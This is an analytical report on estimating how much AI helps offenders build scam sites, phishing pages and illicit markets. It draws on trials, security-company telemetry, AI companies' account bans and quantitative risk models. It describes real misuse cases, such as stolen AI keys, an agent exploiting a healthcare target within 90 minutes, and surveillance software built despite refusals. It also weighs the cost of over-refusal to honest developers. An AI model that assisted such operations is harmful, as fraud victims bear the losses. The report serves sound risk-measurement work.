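AI adds most for people who cannot get a kit. Secrecy probably keeps few people from getting a phishing kit, since EvilTokens' operators advertise openly on the messaging app Telegram and anyone can join the forums in the study by Hughes and colleagues. Price may stop more people, because $1,500 is a lot for a teenager, though very little for a scam compound. Others may fear that the seller will cheat them or is working with the police.

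A person can also have access to hundreds of kits without having one that suits the task. BlueKit's 97 brands don't help someone who wants to imitate a small local bank. One member of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied spent an hour trying ten ready-made scripts for sorting email, and none did quite what was needed. ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. That task appears to have been harmless, but the same could happen with an unusual scam. Evaluators estimating how many people have a kit should therefore count only kits that suit the task.

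### Averaging over people with and without kits

If k is the share of would-be offenders who can get a suitable kit, then

average uplift = (1 − k) × gain without a kit + k × gain with a kit

In the invented four-group trial described earlier, AI raised success by 18 percentage points without a kit and by 6 points with one. If 80 per cent of people can get a kit, the average uplift is

0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 6 = 3.6 + 4.8 = 8.4 points

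Among 1,000 people, AI would lead to 84 more successes, with 36 among the 200 people without a kit and 48 among the 800 with one. Evaluators who ignored kits and applied the no-kit increase to everyone would predict 180 more successes. Evaluators who assumed AI adds nothing for people with kits would predict 36, missing more than half of the additional successes.

The 8.4-point estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about −2 to 19 even if k is exactly 80 per cent. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the estimated gain among people with kits, who make up four-fifths of the population. Researchers who expect most offenders to have kits should therefore put most of their participants in the two kit groups. Assigning about five-sixths of the same 400 people to those groups would narrow the interval the most, to about −1 to 17.

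The table shows how the results change with k. Its success rates are averages of the rates in the four groups: 10 per cent with neither AI nor a kit, 28 per cent with AI only, 60 per cent with a kit only, and 66 per cent with both.

| Share with a kit (k) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 47% | 12 points |
| 80% | 50% | 58.4% | 8.4 points |
| 95% | 57.5% | 64.1% | 6.6 points |

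The formula treats k as fixed, but AI could change it. Suppose AI makes kits so much cheaper to produce that the share of people with one rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Because of these AI-written kits, people who don't use AI themselves would succeed 50 per cent of the time instead of 35. Using AI directly would add an average of 8.4 points, down from 12, so AI's total effect would be to raise success by 23.4 points, from 35 to 58.4 per cent. A researcher who repeated the trial would measure only the 8.4 points and might conclude that AI had become less important.

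Police and companies can also lower k. After Microsoft led action against the phishing service Tycoon2FA in March 2026, the volume of phishing linked to it fell by 92 per cent, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). If similar action cut k from 80 to 50 per cent, the success rate would fall by 15 percentage points among people without AI but by only 11.4 among people with it, so AI would cancel about a quarter of the effect. The change in k after March is unknown because the 92 per cent covers only phishing linked to Tycoon2FA. Its customers may have switched to another service, such as EvilTokens, which was already on sale.

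The calculation also assumes that people without kits would gain as much from AI as the trial participants who did not receive one. The trial assigned kits at random, but people who lack one in real life may also have less money, fewer criminal contacts and less skill, any of which could change how much AI helps them. Researchers could partly check this by measuring participants' skill beforehand and estimating the two gains separately at each skill level.

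For scam sites, the low prices and open advertising suggest that k is high, though nobody has measured it. Nobody knows k or either of the two gains for anonymous markets and abuse platforms. Evaluators who run a trial on anonymous markets should therefore publish the gains with and without a kit, along with their average at several values of k.

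## Evidence from live sites and user accounts

Trials and model tests show what people could do with AI, but offenders may do something else. Security companies can see malicious sites once they are online, and AI companies can see what users ask their models to do. Both publish records of actual misuse.

### Malicious pages on AI site builders

Lovable, the site builder that resisted abuse least in Guardio's test, often appears in real attacks. Proofpoint, which screens business email, reports in *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* that it detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable URLs each month from February 2025.

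In some of these attacks, the Lovable page did very little. One campaign that February sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The link opened a Lovable page with an arithmetic puzzle, and solving it took the victim to a fake Microsoft login page run through Tycoon, a rented phishing service. The passwords were stolen on the fake login page. The operators used AI only for the puzzle page, which would have been easy to make without it.

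Other operators relied more on the builder. In June 2025, nearly 3,500 messages directed recipients to a site impersonating the delivery company UPS. The site itself collected card details and passed them to the operator. It came from a project that any Lovable user could copy, because Lovable made free users' projects public. Anyone who copied it could change the brand with one request, so the AI-built site served as a free phishing kit. Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it.

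*VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025) gives a larger count. The researchers, who work for Gen, the company that sells Norton antivirus software, looked at 40 AI site builders. From January to August 2025, Gen blocked about 140,000 malicious sites that it describes as AI-generated, or roughly 580 a day. Nearly half imitated login pages, and about a quarter concerned cryptocurrency. Some of the 140,000 may have been built without AI, because the article doesn't explain how Gen identified AI-generated sites, and the hosts in its examples include Webflow and Squarespace, where using AI is optional.

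Gen also says it protected nearly 190,000 customers, or about 1.4 customers per blocked site. Many of the sites probably reached few of Gen's customers, although scammers also target people who don't use its products.

### What Unit 42's percentages measure

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured which types of AI service were misused for phishing. Website generators accounted for 40.4 per cent of the misuse it detected and code assistants for 0.3 per cent. These are shares of detected AI-service misuse, not of all phishing. Unit 42 gives no total and does not say whether it counted pages, addresses or attacks.

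The same article reports how ordinary AI use divides among these services in the company's monitoring data.

| Type of AI service | Share of ordinary AI use | Share of AI misuse for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Website generators | 4.3% | 40.4% |
| Writing assistants | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| Chatbots | 13.2% | 10.5% |
| Media generators | 24.5% | 8.4% |
| AI platforms and services | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| Meeting assistants | 1.3% | 3.5% |
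| Data and workflow tools | 15.8% | 3.2% |
| Code assistants | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Website generators' share of the misuse is more than nine times their share of ordinary use, while code assistants' share of the misuse is about an eighth of their share of ordinary use. This ranking seems to reflect where phishers put their pages more than how they wrote them. Unit 42 found that phishers used writing assistant platforms mainly to host pages, which were simple and showed no clear signs of AI. Meeting assistants probably made the list for the same reason, since phishers don't need one to write a fake login page. Code assistants' low share may therefore not mean that phishers have little interest in them.

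A site made with a hosted builder is easy to recognise because the builder's name normally appears in the address, unless the operator pays for a separate one. A coding assistant gives the user files that can go on any server, and the finished page need not identify the assistant. Unit 42 might therefore be unable to distinguish someone who had an agent write a fake bank page and then rented a server for it from any other phisher. This makes the 0.3 per cent figure very weak evidence of how often phishers use coding assistants.

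### Accounts that Anthropic banned

Coding assistants are far more prominent in an AI company's records. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four in five of the account holders had misused Claude Code. This is consistent with Unit 42's figure, because Anthropic can see people using its AI to write code that outsiders would not trace to an AI. The two companies also studied different offenders, and two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's sample involved developing malware.

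The researchers compared each account's activity with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking computer systems. This gave 13,873 observations, nearly 17 per account, so the figure counts techniques, not attacks or people. It also provides little evidence about illicit markets, because a drug market's software doesn't attack anyone's computer, so building one doesn't fit the catalogue well.

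Each account also received a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points depended on the person's intent, skill and methods, up to 35 on how much the model and product could enable the harm, and up to 30 on the impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier.

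The evidence for that is weak. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also chose the 832 accounts from a larger set of bans because these had enough detail to analyse. If investigators got better at documenting serious cases, the average score would rise even without a change in users' behaviour. The score also does not compare what people did with Claude to what they could have done without it, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more uplift.

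Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines uplift as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Anthropic's investigators judge this by speed, scale and depth. They can observe only what the person did with AI, so they have to estimate what the person would have done without it. Anthropic also says that it picked the most notable and novel cases and that these "aren't typical misuse", so they cannot show how common any kind of misuse is.

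### A shop for stolen card data

In one of those cases, a French-speaking operator, a suspected affiliate of the data-theft group ShinyHunters, ran an illicit shop that sold stolen payment-card records with the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. To find ways into companies' systems, the operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

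The group also stole AI keys, which let software use a paying customer's AI account. For about three weeks, attackers used one of these keys to attack other organisations, and this operator used it to keep developing the shop.

This case is good evidence that offenders use AI to work on illicit shops, but weak evidence that AI makes novices more capable. The operator already had a shop and could run a complicated collection system, although they left the address of one of their own servers exposed. The case looks more like a capable offender working faster than a beginner gaining a new ability.

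When an offender uses a stolen key, the requests appear to come from the key's owner, so a count of malicious accounts would miss the offender or wrongly include the victim.

An earlier Anthropic report (2025) also includes a card shop. According to ASIS International, a Spanish-speaking person used Claude Code to build and maintain the invitation-only site. A shop with one seller is simpler to build than a market like Incognito.

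Well-documented cases of someone using a coding assistant to build a drug market or an abuse platform are much harder to find. The closest is the nude-image service from the forum study. Perhaps few offenders use AI this way, or perhaps AI companies don't recognise those who do. Anthropic reports that Claude refused requests for profiling and propaganda from users linked to Iranian security agencies, but complied with many of their requests for surveillance software. Someone who asks for a shop with several sellers and never mentions drugs gives the company even less reason to investigate.

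Banning a user may come too late to stop what they have built. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on the service's own computers with other AI models, so the ban ended the consultant's work with Claude but not the surveillance. An illicit market on its owner's server would likewise stay online after a ban.

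### Scam networks in OpenAI's records

OpenAI has more cases involving scam sites. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing work more efficient and error-free. Scripps News reports that operations apparently based in Cambodia, Burma and Nigeria used ChatGPT to create fake investment websites and invent financial advisers. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

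OpenAI benefits from that conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible for large scam groups, which could already get websites. It may not hold for people who had no website before. OpenAI also sees only the work that offenders do with its own products. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, says that offenders may use different AI models at different points in their work. If a scammer gets a page's text from ChatGPT and its code from another company's agent, OpenAI's records will understate how much AI helped.

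OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated police. A count of cases by type of scam would include this network four times. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, so the number of cases it reports depends partly on what other companies notice and pass on.

Two other cases involve code to automate tasks surrounding a site, which a website-building trial would miss. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes propaganda accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several social networks. *Crypto Scammer Uses Claude Code on 100K+ Numbers in Vishing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found a scammer who used Claude Code on more than 100,000 phone numbers in a campaign of fraudulent messages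 and calls.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its announcement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns break-ins, not the building of illicit sites. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers ran automated hacking software designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited known weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the agency believes the tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

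An attack that is not novel can still involve a great deal of uplift. Johnson quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model for a way in, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a familiar type of weakness. The AI may only have saved the attacker some time, or it may have supplied the whole ability to carry out the attack, even though thousands of other people already had that ability. The NCSC's remark about typical attackers does not establish how much AI helped the least skilled ones.

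The start of the rise is also uncertain. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that AI was helping to uncover many more software flaws but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September. The two statements may refer to different attacks, or victims may have taken weeks to discover and report the attacks.

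The NCSC's report makes it risky to assume that the forum study's finding of little disruption still held in late 2026, but the report cannot be used to estimate uplift for scam sites or markets.

### Why counts of AI-built sites do not measure uplift

Even an exact count of AI-built scam sites would not show how many existed because of AI. Some operators would otherwise have used a kit, as the Tycoon customers did. Others may have chosen an AI builder for its hosting. Lovable's hosting was free and put pages on a legitimate company's domain, which email filters cannot block without also blocking honest users. Trend Micro, another security company, advises organisations to watch trusted domains for abuse.

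Site counts are also a poor measure of the number of offenders. The operator in the Operation Alice case had more than 373,000 addresses, well over twice the number of sites in Gen's count. If AI lets existing operators replace their sites more often, the count will rise without anyone new entering the business.

Changes in detection can produce a trend by themselves. If there are 10,000 malicious sites every month and a company's detection rate rises from 30 to 60 per cent, its count doubles from 3,000 to 6,000. Counts can equally understate AI's effect, because they may omit pages written with a coding assistant and hosted elsewhere. The published figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on that effect.

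Proofpoint, Palo Alto Networks and Gen sell protection against these attacks, so they benefit when the threat looks serious. That makes their more modest findings easier to believe. Proofpoint says that AI-written emails and scripts have so far had little impact, and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 calls the phishing pages it found on AI site builders relatively rudimentary. Proofpoint's claim that the barrier to entry "has never been lower" needs more evidence, because the company did not measure how many operators were new or unskilled.

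### Before-and-after comparisons

A sudden change in what AI offers can get researchers closer to cause and effect. In July 2025, according to Proofpoint, Lovable introduced checks that block malicious sites while users are creating them, and daily scans of published ones. Researchers could compare the number of malicious Lovable sites before and after that month with the number on a builder that changed nothing. If A is the monthly number on Lovable and B the number on the other builder, then

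estimated effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both builders equally, such as a busy season for phishing. This works only if the two numbers would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly check this by looking at earlier months.

The main confounder is displacement, because offenders whom Lovable blocks may move to the other builder. Suppose the safeguards cut malicious sites on Lovable from 30,000 to 21,000 a month, but 6,000 of those 9,000 sites move to the other builder, raising its count from 20,000 to 26,000. The formula gives an effect of −15,000, although the total across both builders has fallen by only 3,000. Researchers should choose a comparison that offenders are unlikely to switch to, and also count malicious sites on as many hosts as they can.

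Some people who leave Lovable may switch to a phishing kit hosted elsewhere, so researchers would also have to count ordinary phishing pages. A lasting fall in the combined total would suggest that Lovable had given some people an ability they could not easily replace, but it would not show whether they had needed the AI or the free hosting.

An established host that adds AI would provide a better test of the AI's effect, and Unit 42 notes that many website builders have recently added it. The hosting stays much the same, so if malicious sites then increase more there than on similar hosts without AI, the new feature is more likely to be the cause. The main confounder is anything else the host changes at the same time, such as offering a free trial to promote the feature.

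Researchers could study illicit sites before and after the release of a much better coding model. Everyone can usually get the model at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group of offenders to compare against. Researchers could instead compare kinds of site, because a better model should make more difference to markets with accounts and payments than to single pages that pass visitors on to a kit. The main confounder is police action, since closing one large market can lead to several new ones whether or not a new model has come out. People also adopt models gradually and competitors release their own, so it is hard to tell when any effect should begin.

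### Tracking first-time operators

If AI coding assistants let people build illicit sites that they couldn't build before, some of those people should be running such sites for the first time. Researchers could try to identify these newcomers by checking whether each new site shares code, payment addresses or contact details with earlier ones. They could then see whether the number of newcomers rises after AI improves.

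Experienced offenders who change their identity are the main confounder, because they look like newcomers. Suppose 100 people launch sites in a month and 20 of them are newcomers. If researchers recognise 90 per cent of the 80 experienced operators, they will wrongly count the other eight as newcomers and report 28. If they recognise only 60 per cent, they will report 52.

AI could cause this drop in recognition. Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to identify them by their tools. Similarly, if scammers have an agent write every site from scratch, their sites would no longer share the kind of files that linked the fake AI subscription sites to one another. An apparent wave of beginners might then be mostly experienced operators using new code. Payment records and interviews with people who have been arrested would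 be less affected, though arrests come late and the interviews miss anyone who isn't caught.

### Following prices

Hughes and colleagues suggest using prices to judge how well safeguards work, and give the same nude-image service as an example. They reason that customers would be unlikely to pay for such images if any untrained user could make them with an ordinary AI product, so the existence of a paid service suggests that safeguards were having some effect. A falling price could then suggest that the safeguards were weakening.

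The same idea could apply to websites, but researchers would also need to know how many are sold. Suppose the price of a custom scam page falls from $200 to $100. Sellers should sell more pages if AI has made their work cheaper, but fewer if customers have started making their own with AI. A fall in sales along with the price would be better evidence that AI lets people without programming skills make pages they used to have to buy.

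The main confounder is competition, as it is for kit prices. Police action against a large seller could also raise prices even while AI was making pages easier to build. Researchers could compare page prices with the price of a service AI cannot easily perform, such as withdrawing stolen money. That would account for changes across the whole criminal economy, but not for those that affect only website sellers. They would also need the prices customers actually pay, which may be well below advertised prices.

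## From an uplift figure to an estimate of added crime

A trial might find that an AI raises novices' chance of building a working scam site by eight percentage points. A company deciding whether to release that AI would also want to know how many more people will lose money. Risk models try to estimate this by multiplying four numbers:

expected harm per year = number of offenders × attempts per offender × chance of success × harm per success

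AI could raise any of the four, and a trial mainly informs the chance of success. The other terms need different evidence.

| Term | Studies that inform it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of offenders | Forum studies, tracking of first-time operators, kit prices | Experienced offenders can look like newcomers |
| Attempts per offender | Time savings in trials, counts of live sites | One person can run thousands of addresses |
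| Chance of success | Randomised trials, with model tests as a rough guide | "Success" usually means only that the software works |
| Harm per success | Court records, victims' reports, payment records | A few large cases can dominate the average |

Counting every working site as a successful crime can inflate an estimate tenfold. In the invented trial with kits, AI led to 84 more working sites per 1,000 people when 80 per cent of people had a kit. If each site were a scam that took $5,000, the added harm would be $420,000. If only one in ten of those sites found a victim, the added harm would be $42,000.

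### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this equation to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to spying by leading states. None involves building a market or an abuse platform, but the models show how much guesswork it takes to convert an uplift figure into a monetary estimate.

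The one they document most fully covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals copy a firm's files, lock the originals and demand payment. The researchers split the attack into nine steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and estimated the chance of completing each one. Without AI, the chance is 60 per cent for getting into the firm's network, 50 per cent for running malicious code there, and between 65 and 90 per cent for each of the other seven steps. The attackers have to complete all nine, so the researchers multiply the chances, which gives the whole attack a 6.4 per cent chance of success. Each step already has at least a 50 per cent chance, so an AI that made any single step certain could at most double the overall rate.

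They had less to go on for the number of offenders. They started from a rough count of 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware, and assumed that about 200 were teams of around ten people. They then kept only the share likely to attack firms of this size in this particular way. That left about ten teams, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. With 200 attempts per team a year and harm of $815,000 per successful attack, the equation gives about $104 million a year. (Murray and colleagues round the harm to $0.8 million and get $102 million.)

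To account for AI, the researchers asked experts how each number would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve hacking problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the ransomware model, discussed their answers and revised them. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by SaferAI, which led the work.

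For the other eight models, the researchers used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, each told to answer as a particular specialist, such as a malware analyst. Both groups estimated the ransomware model, and there the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of teams, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large.

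The table applies the equation to the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware model, with AI available in late 2025.

| Term | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per team per year | 200 | 215 | 1.1 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 1.7 |
| Harm per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected harm per year | $104 million | $260 million | 2.5 |

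A trial that measured only the chance of success would have given an estimate of a 1.7-fold rise. Small increases in the other three terms bring the estimate to 2.5-fold.

These figures come from multiplying best guesses together, which hides the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues instead drew 100,000 random combinations from the simulated experts' ranges. With late-2025 AI, 90 per cent of the results lay between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, a 200-fold range. With an AI that could solve even the hardest benchmark tasks they used, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the second range is probably the better guide to late 2026, but the two overlap so much that it makes little difference which one is used.

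Late-2025 AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine models. Expected harm fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The decrease is partly an artefact of the simulated experts often giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and no single term drove the increase in every model.

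The modeled scenario closest to a scam site showed the largest increase from late-2025 AI. In it, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 researches a firm, gets into its mailbox by phishing, and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice. The simulated experts expected AI to help with research and with writing personal messages, which is plausible. One human expert checked their answers for implausible values, but the size of the increase still deserves little weight. Neither benchmark tests deception, so the simulated experts had to infer an AI's usefulness for phishing from its skill at hacking puzzles.

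All nine models also assume that offenders have unrestricted access to the AI, that defences stay the same, and that the terms do not affect one another. A reader of SaferAI's post objected that attacks might multiply if they became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more if their losses grew. SaferAI agreed and called the models' static nature "probably the biggest drawback for now". SaferAI has not yet checked the models against records of real attacks.

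The same reader would rather ask experts directly about total damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a survey published by the research organisation GovAI, did something similar for programs that spread on their own between computers. When the experts assumed that AI with the relevant capability was widely available, their median estimate of annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Experts asked this way can take defenders' reactions into account, but others cannot see how they did so. With SaferAI's approach, people can at least see which number they disagree about.

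### Where AI makes an attack cheaper

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) focus on the resources offenders need rather than the damage they cause. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the resources needed for stages of an attack that used to require rare skills or months of work. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven common types of attack, and looked for the bottlenecks in each.

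One definition of a bottleneck is any phase that takes at least 10 per cent of an attack's resources. A bottleneck may not be the step where most attempts fail, because a phase can be slow and expensive yet rarely go wrong. An AI that reduces the resources a bottleneck requires lets offenders make more attempts, while one that helps with the step where they usually fail raises their chance of success.

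Ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and money needed to repeat thirteen major attacks without AI, to find which phases used the most resources. On average, preparing the malicious code and tools took 36 per cent of the resources, and researching the target took 19 per cent. If an AI eliminated all the time and money spent on preparation, an attacker would still need 64 per cent of the original resources.

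Those percentages do not apply to scam sites, because the researchers chose the thirteen attacks for their exceptional impact. One was Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. For phishing, they list three bottlenecks without giving percentages: gathering information about the target, creating the malicious link or attachment, and delivering it. A coding assistant could build the page behind the link, but the attack would still require researching the target and delivering the link.

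The researchers then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 security challenges, and concluded that AI at the time mainly offered attackers speed and scale. That result is long out of date, but evaluators can repeat the method with each new model. They would also need to look for the bottlenecks again, because these can change as AI improves. According to the human experts in SaferAI's study, ransomware attackers without AI fail more often at gaining administrator rights than at spreading through the network, while attackers with late-2025 AI fail more often at spreading.

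### If coding is a fifth of the work

Suppose that coding makes up 20 per cent of the labour of running an illicit site. If s is coding's share of the labour and AI makes the coding k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding is 20 per cent of the work, an AI that makes coding five times as fast makes the whole operation only 1.19 times as fast. An AI that does all of the coding instantly still leaves 80 per cent of the work, so the operation can become at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast. At that limit, an operator who used to run four sites could run five. In the risk equation, attempts per offender would rise by a quarter, and so would expected harm if the other terms stayed the same.

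The limit is higher if AI does more than write code. If an agent took over another 30 per cent of the work, such as answering customers and restarting servers, the operation could become twice as fast.

There is good evidence from lawful programming that when developers write code faster, the number of finished products rises by much less. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to compare those who adopted AI coding tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180 per cent more sets of code changes. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases, which are packaged versions for others to use.

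The researchers attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort. That is close to zero, the value at which extra code would be useless without a matching increase in human effort. A very high elasticity would mean that code could easily replace that effort.

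Scammers can skip some of this human work, such as code review, so the number of scam pages might rise by more than 30 per cent. But they still need victims. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. If scam sites followed the same pattern, AI would add many sites but few victims. The parallel is loose, because people have to find an app, whereas scammers send messages to their victims.

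### If coding keeps newcomers out

The limit of 1.25 applies only to people who already run sites. Even if coding takes a fifth of an operator's time, it might be what stops other people from starting a site.

Suppose 100 operators run four sites each, 400 in total. If AI makes them 1.25 times as fast, they will run 500. If it also allows another 100 people to start, and they work just as fast, the total will be 1,000 sites, 2.5 times as many as before. Even if each newcomer's site did only half as much harm as an existing operator's, total harm would be almost 1.9 times as high. A fairly modest number of newcomers can therefore add more harm than the speedup for existing operators.

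It is unclear how many newcomers there would be. Hughes and colleagues doubt that coding limits cybercrime, and the human experts who gave estimates for the ransomware model disagreed about whether it does. Some said that the hardest part of joining a ransomware scheme is being accepted, since LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that people could start alone with old ransomware code that is free to download. The reply was that victims are less likely to take a threat seriously from a group they have never heard of.

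A new anonymous market also has to earn users' trust, and many would-be scammers can already use ready-made kits. AI is therefore most likely to bring in newcomers where reputation matters little and no suitable kit exists.

The risk equation is also awkward to use for a new group of offenders. If nobody without programming skills currently runs an anonymous market, the equation multiplies zero offenders by an uplift ratio and still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem for new types of attack. Researchers would have to estimate directly how many people would start, and they can't learn this from a trial, because they recruit the participants and give them the task.

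### What counts as meaningful uplift

A precise estimate would not determine how much added crime is too much. AI companies mostly decide this for themselves, and they usually define their thresholds by what a model can do. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year keeps the baseline from rising, but "meaningful" is not quantified, and SaferAI objects that companies can easily revise such thresholds when they become inconvenient.

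The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also uses the word "meaningful" when it advises companies to look for bottlenecks where AI could give attackers meaningful uplift. A statistical rule like the one by Gupta and colleagues is more exact, but it applies to trial results, not to the amount of crime. A gain of 10 percentage points could mean a handful of extra crimes or thousands, depending on how many people attempt them.

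SaferAI would like regulators to set limits on expected harm instead. US nuclear regulators set a comparable benchmark for reactor core damage of less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Such a limit would be clearer, but current risk models are too imprecise for regulators to enforce it. A ransomware limit of $500 million a year would fall well inside the estimated range for late-2025 AI, so a company and its critics could use the same risk model to reach opposite conclusions. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

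Fraud victims bear most of the harm when a company's safeguards are too loose, whereas safeguards that are too strict waste honest developers' time and may lose the company customers. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to be permissive, which is a good argument for having someone else set the threshold or at least check it. An outsider would still have to count the benefits of access, because, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out, many cyber capabilities help defenders as well as attackers.

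For websites, the main drawback of strict safeguards would be refusals to honest developers, who vastly outnumber offenders. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests to build a shop with several sellers, and 100 of them come from people planning a drug market. A safeguard that blocks 90 per cent of those people and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of everyone else would block 90 offenders and about 10,000 honest developers. If each wrongful refusal costs $20 in lost time, the safeguard costs about $2,200 per blocked offender. If four in five of the blocked offenders then buy a kit or use another AI, the cost rises to about $11,100 per offender actually stopped.

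Refusing to build online shops would be well worthwhile if the average illicit market did millions of dollars of harm, but not if most of them never attracted a buyer. Refusing to copy a bank's login page is much easier to justify, because few honest developers need a copy. A company could reasonably refuse such requests even if the uplift were small, and require much stronger evidence of uplift before refusing to build shops.
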